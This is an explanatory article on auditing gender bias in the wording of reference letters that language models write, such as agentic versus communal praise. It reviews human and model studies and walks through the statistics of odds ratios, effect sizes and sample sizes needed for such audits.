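# Gender bias in language model text that contains no gendered words

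## What gender bias means when a text contains no gendered words

People use language models, which are programs that write text by predicting the next word, to draft reference letters, job applications, advice and stories. Much of that text describes a particular person. Gender bias in it can be obvious, as when a model calls every doctor "he" and every nurse "she", but it can also appear in words that don't refer to gender. For example, a model may write reference letters that praise men for leadership and women for being pleasant to work with.

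Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for reference letters for Kelly and Joseph, a female and a male student, both 22, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the paragraphs they reproduce, ChatGPT praised Kelly's teamwork and "interpersonal skills that make her a pleasure to work with", and called her a respected and "well-liked member" of the academic community. It wrote that Joseph joined engineering clubs, developed "leadership skills" and became a "natural leader" and a role model for his peers.

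Without their names and pronouns, the two paragraphs contain no gendered words, but they still describe the students differently. One student has interpersonal skills and exceptional teamwork, and everybody likes them. The other has leadership skills, and others look up to them. The students' records can't explain the difference, because neither prompt included a record and ChatGPT made up the engineering clubs.

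Two paragraphs cannot establish a pattern, and Wan and colleagues went on to test many more letters. ChatGPT writes a different letter each time it receives the same prompt, and the researchers picked one paragraph from each of the two letters. The prompts differ in name and stated gender, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered. The contrast between the paragraphs is also imperfect, since Kelly's mentions her "exceptional academic performance" and Joseph's mentions volunteering and work in diverse teams.

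A *gender cue* is anything that indicates a person's gender to the model, such as a name, a pronoun, a stated gender or a style of writing. *Matched prompts* are identical except for the gender cue. A *wording difference* is a measured difference between the texts a model generates for men and for women. It is *gender bias* only when the facts given about the person do not justify it.

### How a model arrives at its words

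A model writes one word at a time (strictly, one "token", which may be only a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It then draws a word, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole letter is the product of all these steps:

P(letter | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × P(word 3 | prompt, words 1 and 2) × …

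The probabilities come from training and reflect regularities in the training text. The model is first trained to predict a very large body of human text, and a later stage, post-training, shapes how it answers users. Catarina Belém's AIhub article *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) gives the usual example: in training text, "doctor" and "CEO" occur more often with male pronouns, and "nurse" and "secretary" more often with female ones.

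The prompt appears in every factor of the product, so a gender cue in the prompt can shift the probability of every later word. As an invented example, suppose that after the words "a natural", the model gives "leader" a probability of 60% in a letter about a man and 45% in a letter about a woman. Among a thousand letters of each kind that reach this point, about 600 of those about men and 450 of those about women will contain "natural leader". A letter that already contains "leader" is also more likely to go on to an anecdote about leading something. The difference exists only in the probabilities, not in any rule for describing women differently, so an auditor has to generate many letters to see it.

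### The kinds of praise that researchers count

Researchers took most of their categories from earlier studies of letters written by people. The terms *agentic* and *communal* come from social role theory, a psychological theory of sex differences. It holds that people came to expect assertiveness of men and kindness of women because men historically did more of the work away from home and women did more of the family care. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, turned the theory into word lists. They stress that these expectations are also prescriptive, meaning that they concern how men and women ought to behave, and that women who depart from them are often penalized.

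The contrast between effort and talent has a different origin. Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, coined the term "grindstone adjectives" for words that praise hard work and drew up a list of "standout adjectives". Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, are among those who count ability words as a separate group.

| Kind of language | What it conveys | Examples |
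|---|---|---|
| Agentic | The person leads, decides, asserts or initiates | assertive, confident, ambitious, independent, outspoken |
| Communal | The person helps, cares, cooperates or is pleasant | helpful, kind, sympathetic, tactful, warm |
| Ability | Success comes from talent or intellect | talented, brilliant, gifted, creative |
| Grindstone | Success comes from effort | hardworking, conscientious, meticulous, diligent, dependable |
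| Standout | The person is exceptionally good | excellent, superb, outstanding, exceptional, unparalleled |

Most of these words are compliments, and few applicants would object to any one of them, but the concern is the overall pattern. Trix and Psenka describe a stereotype that associates effort with women and ability with men, so that a woman's hard work seems to compensate for a lack of talent. Under that stereotype, "diligent" can be faint praise for a woman, especially in documents where nearly everything is positive. A difference in wording does not by itself show that readers interpret it this way.

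The categories also overlap. Madera and colleagues put "intellectual" on their agentic list, while Eberhardt and colleagues count it as an ability word. Trix and Psenka class "exceptional" as a standout adjective, and Wan and colleagues give it as an example of agentic wording. Two auditors can therefore score the same letter differently without either making a mistake.

### Three meanings of "implicit"

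Researchers often call this kind of bias "implicit", but they use the word for three different questions.

One question is whether stating a person's gender changes how a model describes them. "Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model" examines this by including a gender cue in the prompt and checking whether the description changes with it.

Gender bias can also mean that a model favors one gender for a person when the prompt gives none, even if the description of the person stays the same. Belém and her co-authors tested 28 models on sentences that read equally well with "he" or "she" and whose other words have almost no statistical link to either pronoun in the training text. Most of the models gave "We appreciate that he's here" a much higher probability than the same sentence with "she". They also gave a higher probability to the male version of a sentence about a flight cancellation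 and to the female version of one about adventurous vacations.

The remaining question is how bias might affect the user. Someone may ask for career advice without mentioning gender, but write in a style that is more common among women or among men, and the advice might change with the style. This would primarily be a finding about style, because many men write in ways that are more common among women, and vice versa.

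A model could do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, leaving the name and gender out of the prompt would stop Kelly's letter from differing from Joseph's, but it wouldn't stop a model from writing "he" when no gender is given.

None of the three is the same as implicit bias in people. *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* defines implicit bias in a standard way, as bias that arises from unconscious associations and stereotypes about members of a social group. This definition assumes a mind with attitudes its owner may not be aware of, but a claim about generated text doesn't need that assumption. When applied to text, "implicit" means only that the difference is present even though no word in the description names a gender, and anyone with enough letters can measure it.

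Even in letters written by people, a difference in wording does not by itself show an unconscious attitude. Madera and colleagues note that the men and women described may have behaved differently, or that a letter writer may have found a man and a woman equally kind but felt more comfortable saying so about the woman. They could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

### What researchers found in human letters

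Trix and Psenka read 312 letters for people whom a large American medical school hired between 1992 and 1995. Grindstone adjectives appeared in 34% of the letters for women and 23% of those for men. "Doubt raisers", their name for hedges, faint praise and irrelevant remarks (one writer noted that the applicant was close to the writer's wife), appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of those for men. Similar shares of letters contained at least one standout adjective, 63% for women and 58% for men, but among those letters the men's averaged 2.0 such words and the women's 1.5. The most common possessive phrases were "her training" and "her teaching" for women and "his research" for men.

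These figures have shaped most later work, but they are weaker evidence than their influence suggests. The school released only the letters of successful applicants. Trix and Psenka did not adjust for the applicants' records, so some of the talk about research could reflect men having more publications. They report a significance test for doubt raisers but none for grindstone adjectives.

Madera and colleagues ran a word-counting program over 624 recommendation letters for applicants to junior posts in a psychology department, and adjusted for factors including publications, honors, teaching and years of postdoctoral work. Letters for women still contained more communal adjectives, and letters for men more agentic ones. A broader measure of agentic language, which counted words such as "earn", "know" and "think", showed no overall difference by the applicant's gender. Both kinds of adjective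 were rare, with communal adjectives making up 0.69% of the words in an average letter and agentic adjectives 0.81%.

Word counts miss the overall impression that a letter leaves. *Gender differences in recommendation letters for postdoctoral fellowships in geoscience* (Dutt, Pfaff and colleagues, 2016) measured that impression by applying the deletion described above for Kelly and Joseph to real letters. An assistant blacked out names, pronouns and other identifying details in 1,224 letters from 54 countries. A reader who did not know the applicant's gender then rated each letter as excellent, good or doubtful. The reader rated 24% of the letters for men as excellent, against 15% of those for women. After adjustment for the letter's length and the writer's region and gender, a woman's odds of an excellent letter rather than a good one were half a man's (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.78).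 Because the names were hidden, the gap cannot come from a rater who favored male names. Dutt and colleagues had no data on qualifications, so the men could have been better qualified, but the team thought it unlikely that female applicants from all over the world would be systematically weaker.

Eberhardt and colleagues ran the largest of these studies and reported the most cautious results. They collected 11,846 letters for 3,721 candidates who applied to one British economics department between 2017 and 2021. They focused on roughly the last 200 words, where the referee sums up the candidate, and scored them on six word lists, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection. In a survey, 195 academic economists broadly agreed with the way the team had sorted the words. After adjustment for the candidate's field, publications and university and for the referee's characteristics,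 women's letters scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher on grindstone words and lower by about the same amount on research words. Men's letters scored higher on ability and standout words, but these gaps were too small to distinguish from chance.

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny for any one candidate. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman's letter would outscore a randomly chosen man's on grindstone words about 51 times in 100. But the gap is hard to attribute to differences between universities or referees. It appeared among candidates from the same university, and differences in how referees described men and women were still detectable when Eberhardt and colleagues compared letters by the same referee.

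They also used a statistical procedure to find the words that best predicted a candidate's gender, without starting from a word list. "Determined" and "hardworking" were associated with women, and "creative" and "thinker" with men. Some of the differences reflected subject matter, because the women and men worked in different fields. For example, "health" and "environment" were associated with women, and "theory" and "finance" with men.

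### When word lists and open-ended searches disagree

Other researchers have found little or no gender difference in letters of recommendation. In *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation*, Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007) found more similarities than differences between men's and women's letters in a sample of 886 for chemistry posts, although men's letters contained more standout words. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, a 2026 study of 431 letters for neurology residents, found no significant gender differences in its main analysis.

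Bernstein, Macy and colleagues compared 1,161 recommendation letters in experimental particle physics, where women hold fewer than 15% of doctorates, with 1,045 in psychology and sociology, where women hold more than 60% (*Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations*, 2021; final version *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, 2022). Measured with the standard word lists, the letters did not describe men as more agentic or outstanding, or women as more communal. Male physicists used more grindstone words, such as "hardworking", about women than about men. However, physicists used these words more than social scientists did about both men and women, so "hardworking" may be a real compliment in a field of large collaborations.

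They then reversed the procedure, starting from every word in every letter and keeping the 405 that differed by gender and could matter. A physicist and a social scientist, neither of whom knew which gender's letters used each word more, reduced these to 63 that signaled support for a candidate. Of the 11 word families that differed clearly in physics, nine were more common in letters for men. "Talented" and its relatives appeared in 28% of men's letters and 21% of women's, "creative" in 17% and 10%, and "intellectual" in 13% and 5%. One of the two that were more common in letters for women was "brilliant", which appeared in 8.6% of women's letters and 3.4% of men's. In social science, 12 of the 16 word families that differed clearly were more common in letters for women.

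The two methods can produce different results from the same letters, partly because a list adds up many words. If letters call women "creative" less often and "brilliant" more often, the total may not change. The methods also count different things. The lists measured what share of a letter's words were on the list, while the open-ended search measured what share of letters used a word at least once. Trix and Psenka had already shown how much this difference matters, because the gap they found in standout adjectives appeared only in how often letters repeated them.

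The open-ended result also needs caution, because searching hundreds of words will turn up some differences by chance. Only three of the 27 final word families would pass a stricter test, and "brilliant" (17 letters for women, 33 for men) is not one of them. Bernstein and colleagues rely on the overall direction of the differences. They give a probability of 0.027 that only two of 11 random differences would favor women, but that is the chance of exactly two. The chance of two or fewer is 0.033. Both figures also depend on the words being independent, and words from the same letters are not independent. The pattern in physics is therefore suggestive, but less firm than the grindstone result in economics.

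Someone auditing a language model can use this literature to decide what to check in a letter: the balance of agentic and communal words, the balance of ability and effort words, repeated superlatives, hedges, and how much the letter discusses actual work. The literature doesn't reliably predict what the audit will find. The best-supported pattern is that women are described with grindstone words. The physics letters are evidence against the stereotype that men get called brilliant.

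### The choice of baseline

In each of these studies, the women and the men were different people, so a gap between their letters may come from the writers, the applicants or both. Each research team had to address this problem. Bernstein and colleagues used one discipline as a baseline for the other. If women's records compare with men's in roughly the same way in physics as in social science, then a wider gap in the physics letters points to bias. The argument is reasonable, but its assumption about the applicants cannot be tested from the letters.

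With a language model the difficulty largely goes away, because an auditor can supply the same facts twice and change only the gender cue. This makes it possible to demand equal wording for equal facts. Let S be a letter's score on some measure, say ability words per thousand, and let x be the facts in the prompt. The gap is

D(x) = (average S over letters for men with facts x) − (average S over letters for women with facts x).

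Under this baseline, the model is unbiased on that measure if D(x) is zero apart from chance. The rule must apply to averages because even two letters from the same prompt will differ.

The alternative is to use human writing as the baseline, so that a model counts as biased only if its gap is wider than the gap in letters that people write. A model can be biased by one baseline and not by the other. For example, a model might use grindstone words in 30% of its letters for women and 25% of its letters for men with identical records. That gap of five percentage points is a bias by the standard of equal wording, but it is also an improvement on the 11-point gap in Trix and Psenka's medical letters.

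Human parity has a practical argument in its favor, because an applicant whose professor would otherwise write the letter may care mainly about whether the model does worse. But the standard depends on which human letters are chosen. To match the particle physicists' letters, a model would have to call women brilliant two and a half times as often as men, and call men talented more often than women. Human letters also reflect both real differences between applicants and the writers' habits, and a model that reproduced the whole gap would reproduce both.

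Even if real letters for women mention teamwork more often, that is a poor reason for a model to mention it in Kelly's letter. A defender could say that the model's job is to predict what professors write, and the prediction may well be right. But readers take the letter as a report on Kelly, and the prompt contained nothing about how she works with other people. This is why the definition of gender bias given earlier refers to the facts about the person. Comparison with human letters is still useful for finding out whether a model makes things better or worse, but a model that is less biased than people can still be biased.

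Equal wording has weaknesses too. It requires a model to describe men and women alike but doesn't restrict what the descriptions say, so a model that called everybody diligent and nobody brilliant would pass. It also requires someone to decide which facts are equivalent. For example, a prompt that mentions the captaincy of a women's rugby team contains an achievement and a gender cue in the same phrase. An auditor who changes "women's" to "men's" and treats the two captaincies as equivalent is making a judgement about rugby that the test provides no basis for.

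## Comparing reference letters written for men and for women

To estimate D(x), an auditor writes matched prompts that differ only in a gender cue, generates letters from both versions, scores every letter and compares the averages. Matching rules out differences in qualifications, but a gap can still come from chance or from something other than gender that the cue suggests, such as age when a name sounds like an older person's.

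Wan and colleagues published the first large study of this kind in 2023. In August of that year, *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* still described the use of models for such letters as almost unexplored. Wan's team audited ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Alpaca, a model from Stanford University. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but later auditors have used the same methods and encountered the same problems.

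### Letters from a name, an age and an occupation

The first part of the study used very short prompts. Each prompt was a request to ChatGPT for a detailed letter for Kelly or Joseph, with one of five ages from 20 to 60 and one of 12 occupations, such as student, chef or podcaster. The 120 combinations produced 60 letters for each name.

The team compared word use with the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (count of the word in men's letters ÷ count of all other words there) ÷ (count of the word in women's letters ÷ count of all other words there)

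For an adjective, "all other words" means all other adjectives. In an invented example, the men's letters contain 50,000 adjectives, 300 of them "talented", and the women's contain 48,000, 240 of them "talented". The odds are 300/49,700 = 0.00604 for men and 240/47,760 = 0.00503 for women, and the ratio is 1.20. Because any single word is a tiny share of the total, this means "talented" is about 20% more frequent in the men's letters. Dividing by the other adjectives corrects for the women's letters having fewer adjectives.

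With only 120 letters, most words are too rare to compare one at a time, so Wan and colleagues pooled them into nine lists.

| List | Some of its words | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | active, ambitious, decisive, logic | 1.25 |
| Agentic | confident, independent, daring, outspoken | 1.18 |
| Ability | talent, genius, brilliant, skill | 1.08 |
| Leadership | executive, manage, lead, led | 1.07 |
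| Standout | excellent, superb, outstanding | 1.06 |
| Professional | career, office, business | 1.00 |
| Communal | help, kind, warm, caring | 0.91 |
| Feminine | gentle, loyal, pleasant, quiet | 0.85 |
| Personal | home, family, married | 0.84 |

Every ratio is in the direction the stereotype predicts, except the one for professional words, which shows no difference. Most of the ratios are close to 1. If Kelly's letters averaged six ability words each, a ratio of 1.08 would mean that Joseph's averaged about six and a half.

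The paper calls these associations significant but reports no significance test for any of the nine lists. A rough check is possible. If *a* and *b* are the counts in the men's and women's letters, and the words are a small share of the text, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is approximately

ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), converted back from logarithms.

If each letter contained six ability words, there would be about 360 for each name. The interval around the ratio of 1.08 would then run from 0.93 to 1.25, which includes 1, or no difference. The real interval would be wider, because the formula treats every word as independent evidence, and a letter that mentions talent once is likely to mention it again. The ratios for ability, leadership and standout words could easily be noise.

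The nine ratios are also not all independent. Nine of the ten entries on the agentic list are also on the masculine list, so the ratios for these lists, which are the two largest, partly count the same words. Some entries also match words that don't describe the applicant. The agentic list includes every word that begins with "confiden", so it counts the stock phrase "I can confidently say" in a sample letter for Joseph, though the phrase describes the writer's confidence.

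### Letters from gender-swapped biographies

People who ask a model for a letter usually supply some facts, so the larger part of the study did the same. The team took biographies from Wikipedia, drew two paragraphs at random from each, and replaced the person's name with a random first and last name. They then changed the names and pronouns to make male and female versions. The set contained 3,014 biographies of each gender. The prompt told the model to write as a prestigious member of the person's profession.

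ChatGPT wrote a usable letter every time, for a total of 6,028. Alpaca sometimes returned nothing, repeated itself or went off task, and only 4,228 of its letters passed the filter. Dropping the other 30% can leave a letter for a man without its matching letter for a woman, or the reverse, so the Alpaca comparison is less strictly matched.

Comedians, writers and actors make up 61% of the biographies, which is far from a typical pool of job applicants. The swap also leaves traces of the original person. One of Alpaca's letters recommends a man named Christoph for his performance as Shug, a female character in *The Color Purple*. These traces should mostly cancel out when the set includes both versions of a biography, but some prompts still combine a man's name with a woman's career, or the reverse.

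Wan and colleagues then ranked every noun and adjective by its odds ratio and listed the ten most typical of each gender. For ChatGPT, the women's adjectives included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", and the men's included "respectful", "reputable" and "authentic". Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters* quoted these words as evidence of the bias. It left out "kind", "humble", "generous" and "charming", which are also among ChatGPT's ten most typical adjectives for men. "Kind" is on the study's list of communal words. The women's nouns included "trailblazer", "icon" and "force", and "force" is on the list of agentic words. Alpaca's adjectives for men included "reliable", "punctual" and "dependable", which are close to the grindstone words that researchers expect in letters for women.

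Ranking words by odds ratio also favors rare words, whose ratios vary widely by chance. No stereotype explains why "weekly", "multi" and "environmental" are among ChatGPT's top adjectives for women, or why "orange" is among Alpaca's for men. In the invented example above, suppose "weekly" appeared twice in the men's letters and eight times in the women's. Its ratio would be 0.24, a much bigger imbalance than the 1.20 for "talented". But its 95% interval would run from 0.05 to 1.13, which includes 1, while the interval for "talented" would run from 1.01 to 1.42. "Talented" is therefore better evidence of a difference, yet the ranking would put "weekly" far above it. The eight uses could even come from a few letters about one podcaster with a weekly show. An auditor can avoid this problem by setting a minimum count, or by ranking words by how far the ratio is from 1 relative to its uncertainty.

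The team used a word-embedding association test to confirm that the top words were stereotypical. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The test measures whether one group of words lies closer to women's names or family words than another group does. All of the scores matched the stereotype. However, the team tested only top words that fitted one of the nine lists, which excluded words such as "weekly". Most of those lists come from the stereotypes themselves, so the result mostly confirms that "beauty" has more feminine associations than "expert" in English generally. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT uses either word.

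### From a t statistic to the size of the gap

The best evidence in the study comes from whole sentences. Automatic classifiers labeled each sentence as formal or not, positive or not, and agentic or communal. A letter's score is the percentage of its sentences with the label in question. The team compared the scores with a t-test:

t = (men's average − women's average) ÷ √(*s*ₘ²/*n*ₘ + *s*_f²/*n*_f)

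Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of letters for each gender. A value far from zero means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

The t-test mixes two things together, the size of the gap and the number of letters. Even a trivial gap gives a large t if there are enough letters. The paper doesn't report the average scores, but dividing out the sample size recovers the gap in standard deviations, an effect size known as Cohen's *d*:

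*d* = t × √(1/*n*ₘ + 1/*n*_f)

For ChatGPT's agency score, the effect size is 10.47 × √(2/3,014) = 0.27. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check the conversion because it reports both t and the effect size for a set of model-written career essays. Its t of 1.62, with 400 essays per gender, converts to 0.115, the same effect size it reports.

| Model | Score | t | Effect size |
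|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT | Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | Formality | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Alpaca | Positivity | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca | Agency | 8.42 | 0.26 |

The Alpaca effect sizes assume that the surviving letters split evenly by gender.

Wan and colleagues conclude that men's letters score significantly higher than women's on all three measures for both models. The results for ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity are significant only by a lenient standard. The p-values match one-sided tests, which consider only the possibility that men's letters score higher, and the team counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. Under the usual two-sided test, both results have a p-value of about 0.14 and would not be significant.

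The agency gap for ChatGPT has a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵, so chance is not a serious explanation, but the gap is modest. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen man's letter would score higher on agency than a randomly chosen woman's about 58 times in 100. The scores of the career essays had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the letters varied by as much, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations would amount to roughly two-thirds of a sentence in a 15-sentence letter. A reader could not tell from a single letter's agency score whether the model had favored the applicant.

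All of this depends on the classifier, which the team trained on text written by ChatGPT. Wan and Chang (2024) later tested the classifier in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* and found that it was only 66.49% accurate.

### Praise that the biography does not support

A model invents details even when given a biography, as ChatGPT did with Joseph's engineering clubs. No fact in the prompt can justify a gender difference in those invented details. Wan and colleagues printed examples in which ChatGPT described a woman as having an "easygoing nature" and a man with the same biography as having "natural talent", though they chose these examples by hand.

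To find invented content systematically, they used a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. They split each letter into sentences and used the model to compare each sentence with the full biography. They counted a sentence as a hallucination (content that a model makes up) if the biography did not imply it.

The flagged sentences include standard phrases from reference letters as well as invented praise. If a biography says that someone won five awards, the program should accept "She has won several awards" and flag "She is a joy to work with". It should also flag "I have had the pleasure of working with her", because no biography mentions the fictional letter writer.

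The team then tested whether the flagged sentences in men's letters were more formal, positive and agentic than the full letters, and whether those in women's letters were less so. They concluded that both models amplify gender bias when they make up information.

The p-values do not support that conclusion. For ChatGPT, the test of higher formality in men's flagged sentences gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, and the test of lower formality in women's gave 1.00. In a one-sided test, a p-value of 1.00 means that the data point strongly in the opposite direction, so the women's flagged sentences were also more formal than their letters as a whole. Both groups' flagged sentences were also more positive than their letters as a whole. For agency, the women's flagged sentences were less agentic, and the p-value of 1.00 for men means that theirs were too.

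In ChatGPT's letters for both genders, the flagged sentences are more formal, more positive and less agentic than the rest. This is likely because the supported sentences list things the person did, while the flagged ones contain compliments and polite stock phrases. Alpaca's letters show the same pattern, except that the flagged sentences are less formal for both genders.

To show amplification, the paper would have to compare the shift in men's letters with the shift in women's. Suppose 50% of all sentences in men's letters are agentic and 46% in women's, while among flagged sentences the shares are 40% and 30%. Both shares fall, but the gap grows from 4 points to 10, which would be amplification. The paper reports no such comparison, so it remains unknown whether ChatGPT's inventions were more biased than the rest of its text. The paper's definitions also make a finding of bias hard to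 avoid, because flagged sentences that did *not* differ significantly from the full letter would have counted as "bias propagation".

### How many letters an audit needs

An effect size also tells an auditor how many letters to generate. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent letters per gender is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

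The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For *d* = 0.27, this gives about 215 letters per gender, so an auditor should plan for roughly 220. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many.

By this standard, several published audits are too small to reliably find a gap like ChatGPT's. Comparing the 60 letters for Kelly with the 60 for Joseph would have had about a 30% chance of detecting it. *Bias Perpetuates Bias* (Desai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three letters for a "female" surgeon with three for a "male" one. The women's letters more often mentioned compassion and empathy, while the men's more often mentioned reputation and skill. With so few letters, only a gap of about three standard deviations would be reliably detectable. If a word had an even chance of appearing in any letter, it would appear in more of the women's letters than the men's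 about a third of the time by chance, and a reader looking for contrasts has hundreds of words to choose from.

A small audit can't establish the absence of bias either. *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024) compared ChatGPT letters for men and women with identical records who were applying to train as ear, nose and throat surgeons. "Male-associated" words made up 39.15% of the gendered vocabulary in the women's letters and 37.85% in the men's, a difference well within chance (p = 0.77). The applicant's school, research and other activities did change the balance. If auditors invent different records for their male and female applicants, an unmatched hobby alone could therefore create a gap.

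### Two hundred names and six prompts

*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2024) describes a larger experiment on the same generation of ChatGPT, with less clear-cut results. The researchers took 100 historically popular American names for each gender and requested one letter per name for each of six purposes. They registered their predictions in advance. Assistants typed the prompts into ChatGPT by hand, mostly in May and June 2023, and opened a new session for each one. The prompts contained a name and a purpose but no other facts about the person. A word-counting program measured 28 kinds of language, and the team corrected for the number of tests.

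Letters for women's names usually contained more communal words or more words that a guide to unbiased letters lists as "words to avoid", such as "hardworking" and "helpful". Agentic words followed no consistent pattern.

| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words or "words to avoid" |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | No clear difference | More for women |
| Research position in Colorado | No clear difference | No clear difference |
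| Early career award | More for men | No clear difference |
| Career award for a biological scientist | More for women | More for women |
| Kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | More for women | More for women |

ChatGPT described men as more agentic when prompted about the early career award, and women as more agentic when prompted about the award for biologists, so an auditor who tried only one of these prompts could have reached either conclusion. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* summarizes the experiment as showing more agentic terms for men, but this is true of only two of the six prompts.

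Kaplan and colleagues found their most consistent differences in other categories. Letters for women's names had more "social referents" and higher "clout", a score for language typical of people with high status, on five of the six prompts, and more personal pronouns on four. The team interprets the higher clout as a sign of a paternalistic tone, but there may be a simpler explanation. The program counts "she" and "he" as social referents, and social words raise the clout score. If ChatGPT wrote "she" where it would have repeated a man's name, all three measures would rise without any change in how it described the person. Auditors interested in wording other than gendered words should delete pronouns before counting.

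The experiment also shows that a single pair of names can mislead. The team generated 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James with the early career prompt. Mary's letters contained more agentic words than James's, although with that prompt the letters for all 100 women's names together contained fewer than those for the 100 men's names. The comparison of Kelly with Joseph has the same problem, and generating more letters for those two names would not fix it.

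Something besides gender may have affected these results. When Kaplan and colleagues divided James's letters into four batches of 25, the amount of variation differed between the batches on 12 of the language measures, which is more than chance should produce when the name and prompt stay the same. The batches may have differed in the day, the account or the version of ChatGPT behind the website. Five assistants shared the work, and the published methods do not describe how they divided the names. If some of them handled mostly women's names, a difference between sessions could look like a difference between genders, and its direction could change from one prompt to the next. This is speculation, but future studies could easily guard against the problem by mixing male and female prompts in random order and recording the model version.

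### What else a name tells the model

A name suggests more than gender. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found that when GPT wrote résumés for people with Asian and Hispanic names, it added signs that they were immigrants. According to *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a 2026 conference paper, changing only the last name in the prompt changed the content of ChatGPT's letters. Names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest a person's age, and some are more common among richer or poorer families.

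If the women's names in an audit suggest older people than the men's names do, the audit will measure age and gender together. Kaplan and colleagues chose names by their popularity over a century, which does not match the men's and women's names by decade of birth. They also note that one of the men's names, Ryan, is now common for both genders. The random names in the biography study are better in one respect, because the last names for both genders come from the same pool. But the first names come from the women and men who have Wikipedia pages, and those groups may differ in age and nationality.

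One solution is to use many names and match them on race, period and social background. Another is to keep the name and change only the pronouns. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 descriptions of an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery and gave each to ChatGPT-5.0 twice, once about Hannah and once about Eric. They then repeated the test with an applicant called Alex, so that only the pronouns differed.

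Neither version showed a clear difference in agentic or communal words. Hannah's letters had more auxiliary verbs, communication words and personal pronouns than Eric's. None of these differences appeared for Alex, but the female Alex's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "dependable" and "loyal". Mao and colleagues call the differences systematic, but each version involved 30 comparisons besides the two that checked for gendered words, so one or two per version should pass the 5% threshold by chance. They mention no correction for this. The four differences are weak evidence of bias, especially as none appeared in both versions.

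They are also weak evidence that newer models have solved the problem. Agentic words made up 2.15% of Eric's letters and 2.11% of Hannah's. The 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about 0.37 standard deviations in Hannah's favor to 0.50 in Eric's. The older ChatGPT's sentences showed a gap of 0.27, which is well within that interval. The measures differ, since one counts words and the other sentences, but 30 pairs could not have ruled out a bias of that size.

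### Repeated letters and shared biographies

The figure of 220 letters per gender holds only if the letters are independent. Auditors often generate many letters from a few biographies, because generating letters takes almost no work compared with writing realistic biographies. Hossain and colleagues used four pairs of biographies and put 100 names of each gender into each pair. Their 400 essays per gender give a precise measurement for those four imaginary students but a much less precise one for students in general.

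The gap may differ from one biography to the next. A model might treat male and female accountants alike but not male and female comedians. Let *B* be the number of biographies, *m* the number of letters per gender for each biography, σ the standard deviation of letters from the same prompt, and τ the standard deviation of the true gap across biographies. The standard error of the average gap is

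√(τ²/*B* + 2σ²/(*B* × *m*))

Generating more letters per biography shrinks only the second term. If σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, 400 letters spread over four biographies give a standard error of 0.17, while 400 letters on 400 different biographies give 0.07, which is more than twice as precise. With four biographies, the standard error can't fall below 0.15, however many letters the model writes. The same reasoning applies to names and to the purpose of the letter, and it explains why Kaplan and colleagues learned more from six prompts than they would have from six times as many letters on one prompt.

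Using the same biography for a man's letter and a woman's letter reduces the number of letters an auditor needs. Both letters about a prize-winning chef will mention the prizes, and subtracting one score from the other removes that common part. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of *r* and the gap between genders is *d*, the auditor needs about 15.7 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *d*² pairs. With *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.27, that is 108 pairs, compared with 215 if the scores were uncorrelated.

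Wan and colleagues had matched biographies but used a t-test for unrelated groups, which ignores the matching and probably makes their t of 10.47 too low. Their procedure could also turn one biography into several men's and several women's versions, which makes the t too high if the gap between men's and women's letters varies between biographies. They do not report the number of distinct biographies, so it is unclear which error is larger. Averaging the letters for each biography and gender, then comparing the paired averages, avoids both errors.

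## Scoring sentences as agentic or communal

Counting words can detect agency when a single word such as "assertive" expresses it, but often it takes a whole sentence. Wan and Chang give an example from two model-written biographies of athletes. In one, a man has finished marathons, triathlons and obstacle races and keeps "pushing himself to the limit". In the other, a woman "enjoys sharing her love for dance" with students and finds joy in helping them. The first sentence describes achievement and the second describes caring for others, but the word lists that Wan and Chang used matched nothing in either, and a program that rates sentiment labeled both positive. A different list might have matched the sentence about the woman, since the communal list in the 2023 letter study includes "help", but a list of agentic words is unlikely to include "marathons".

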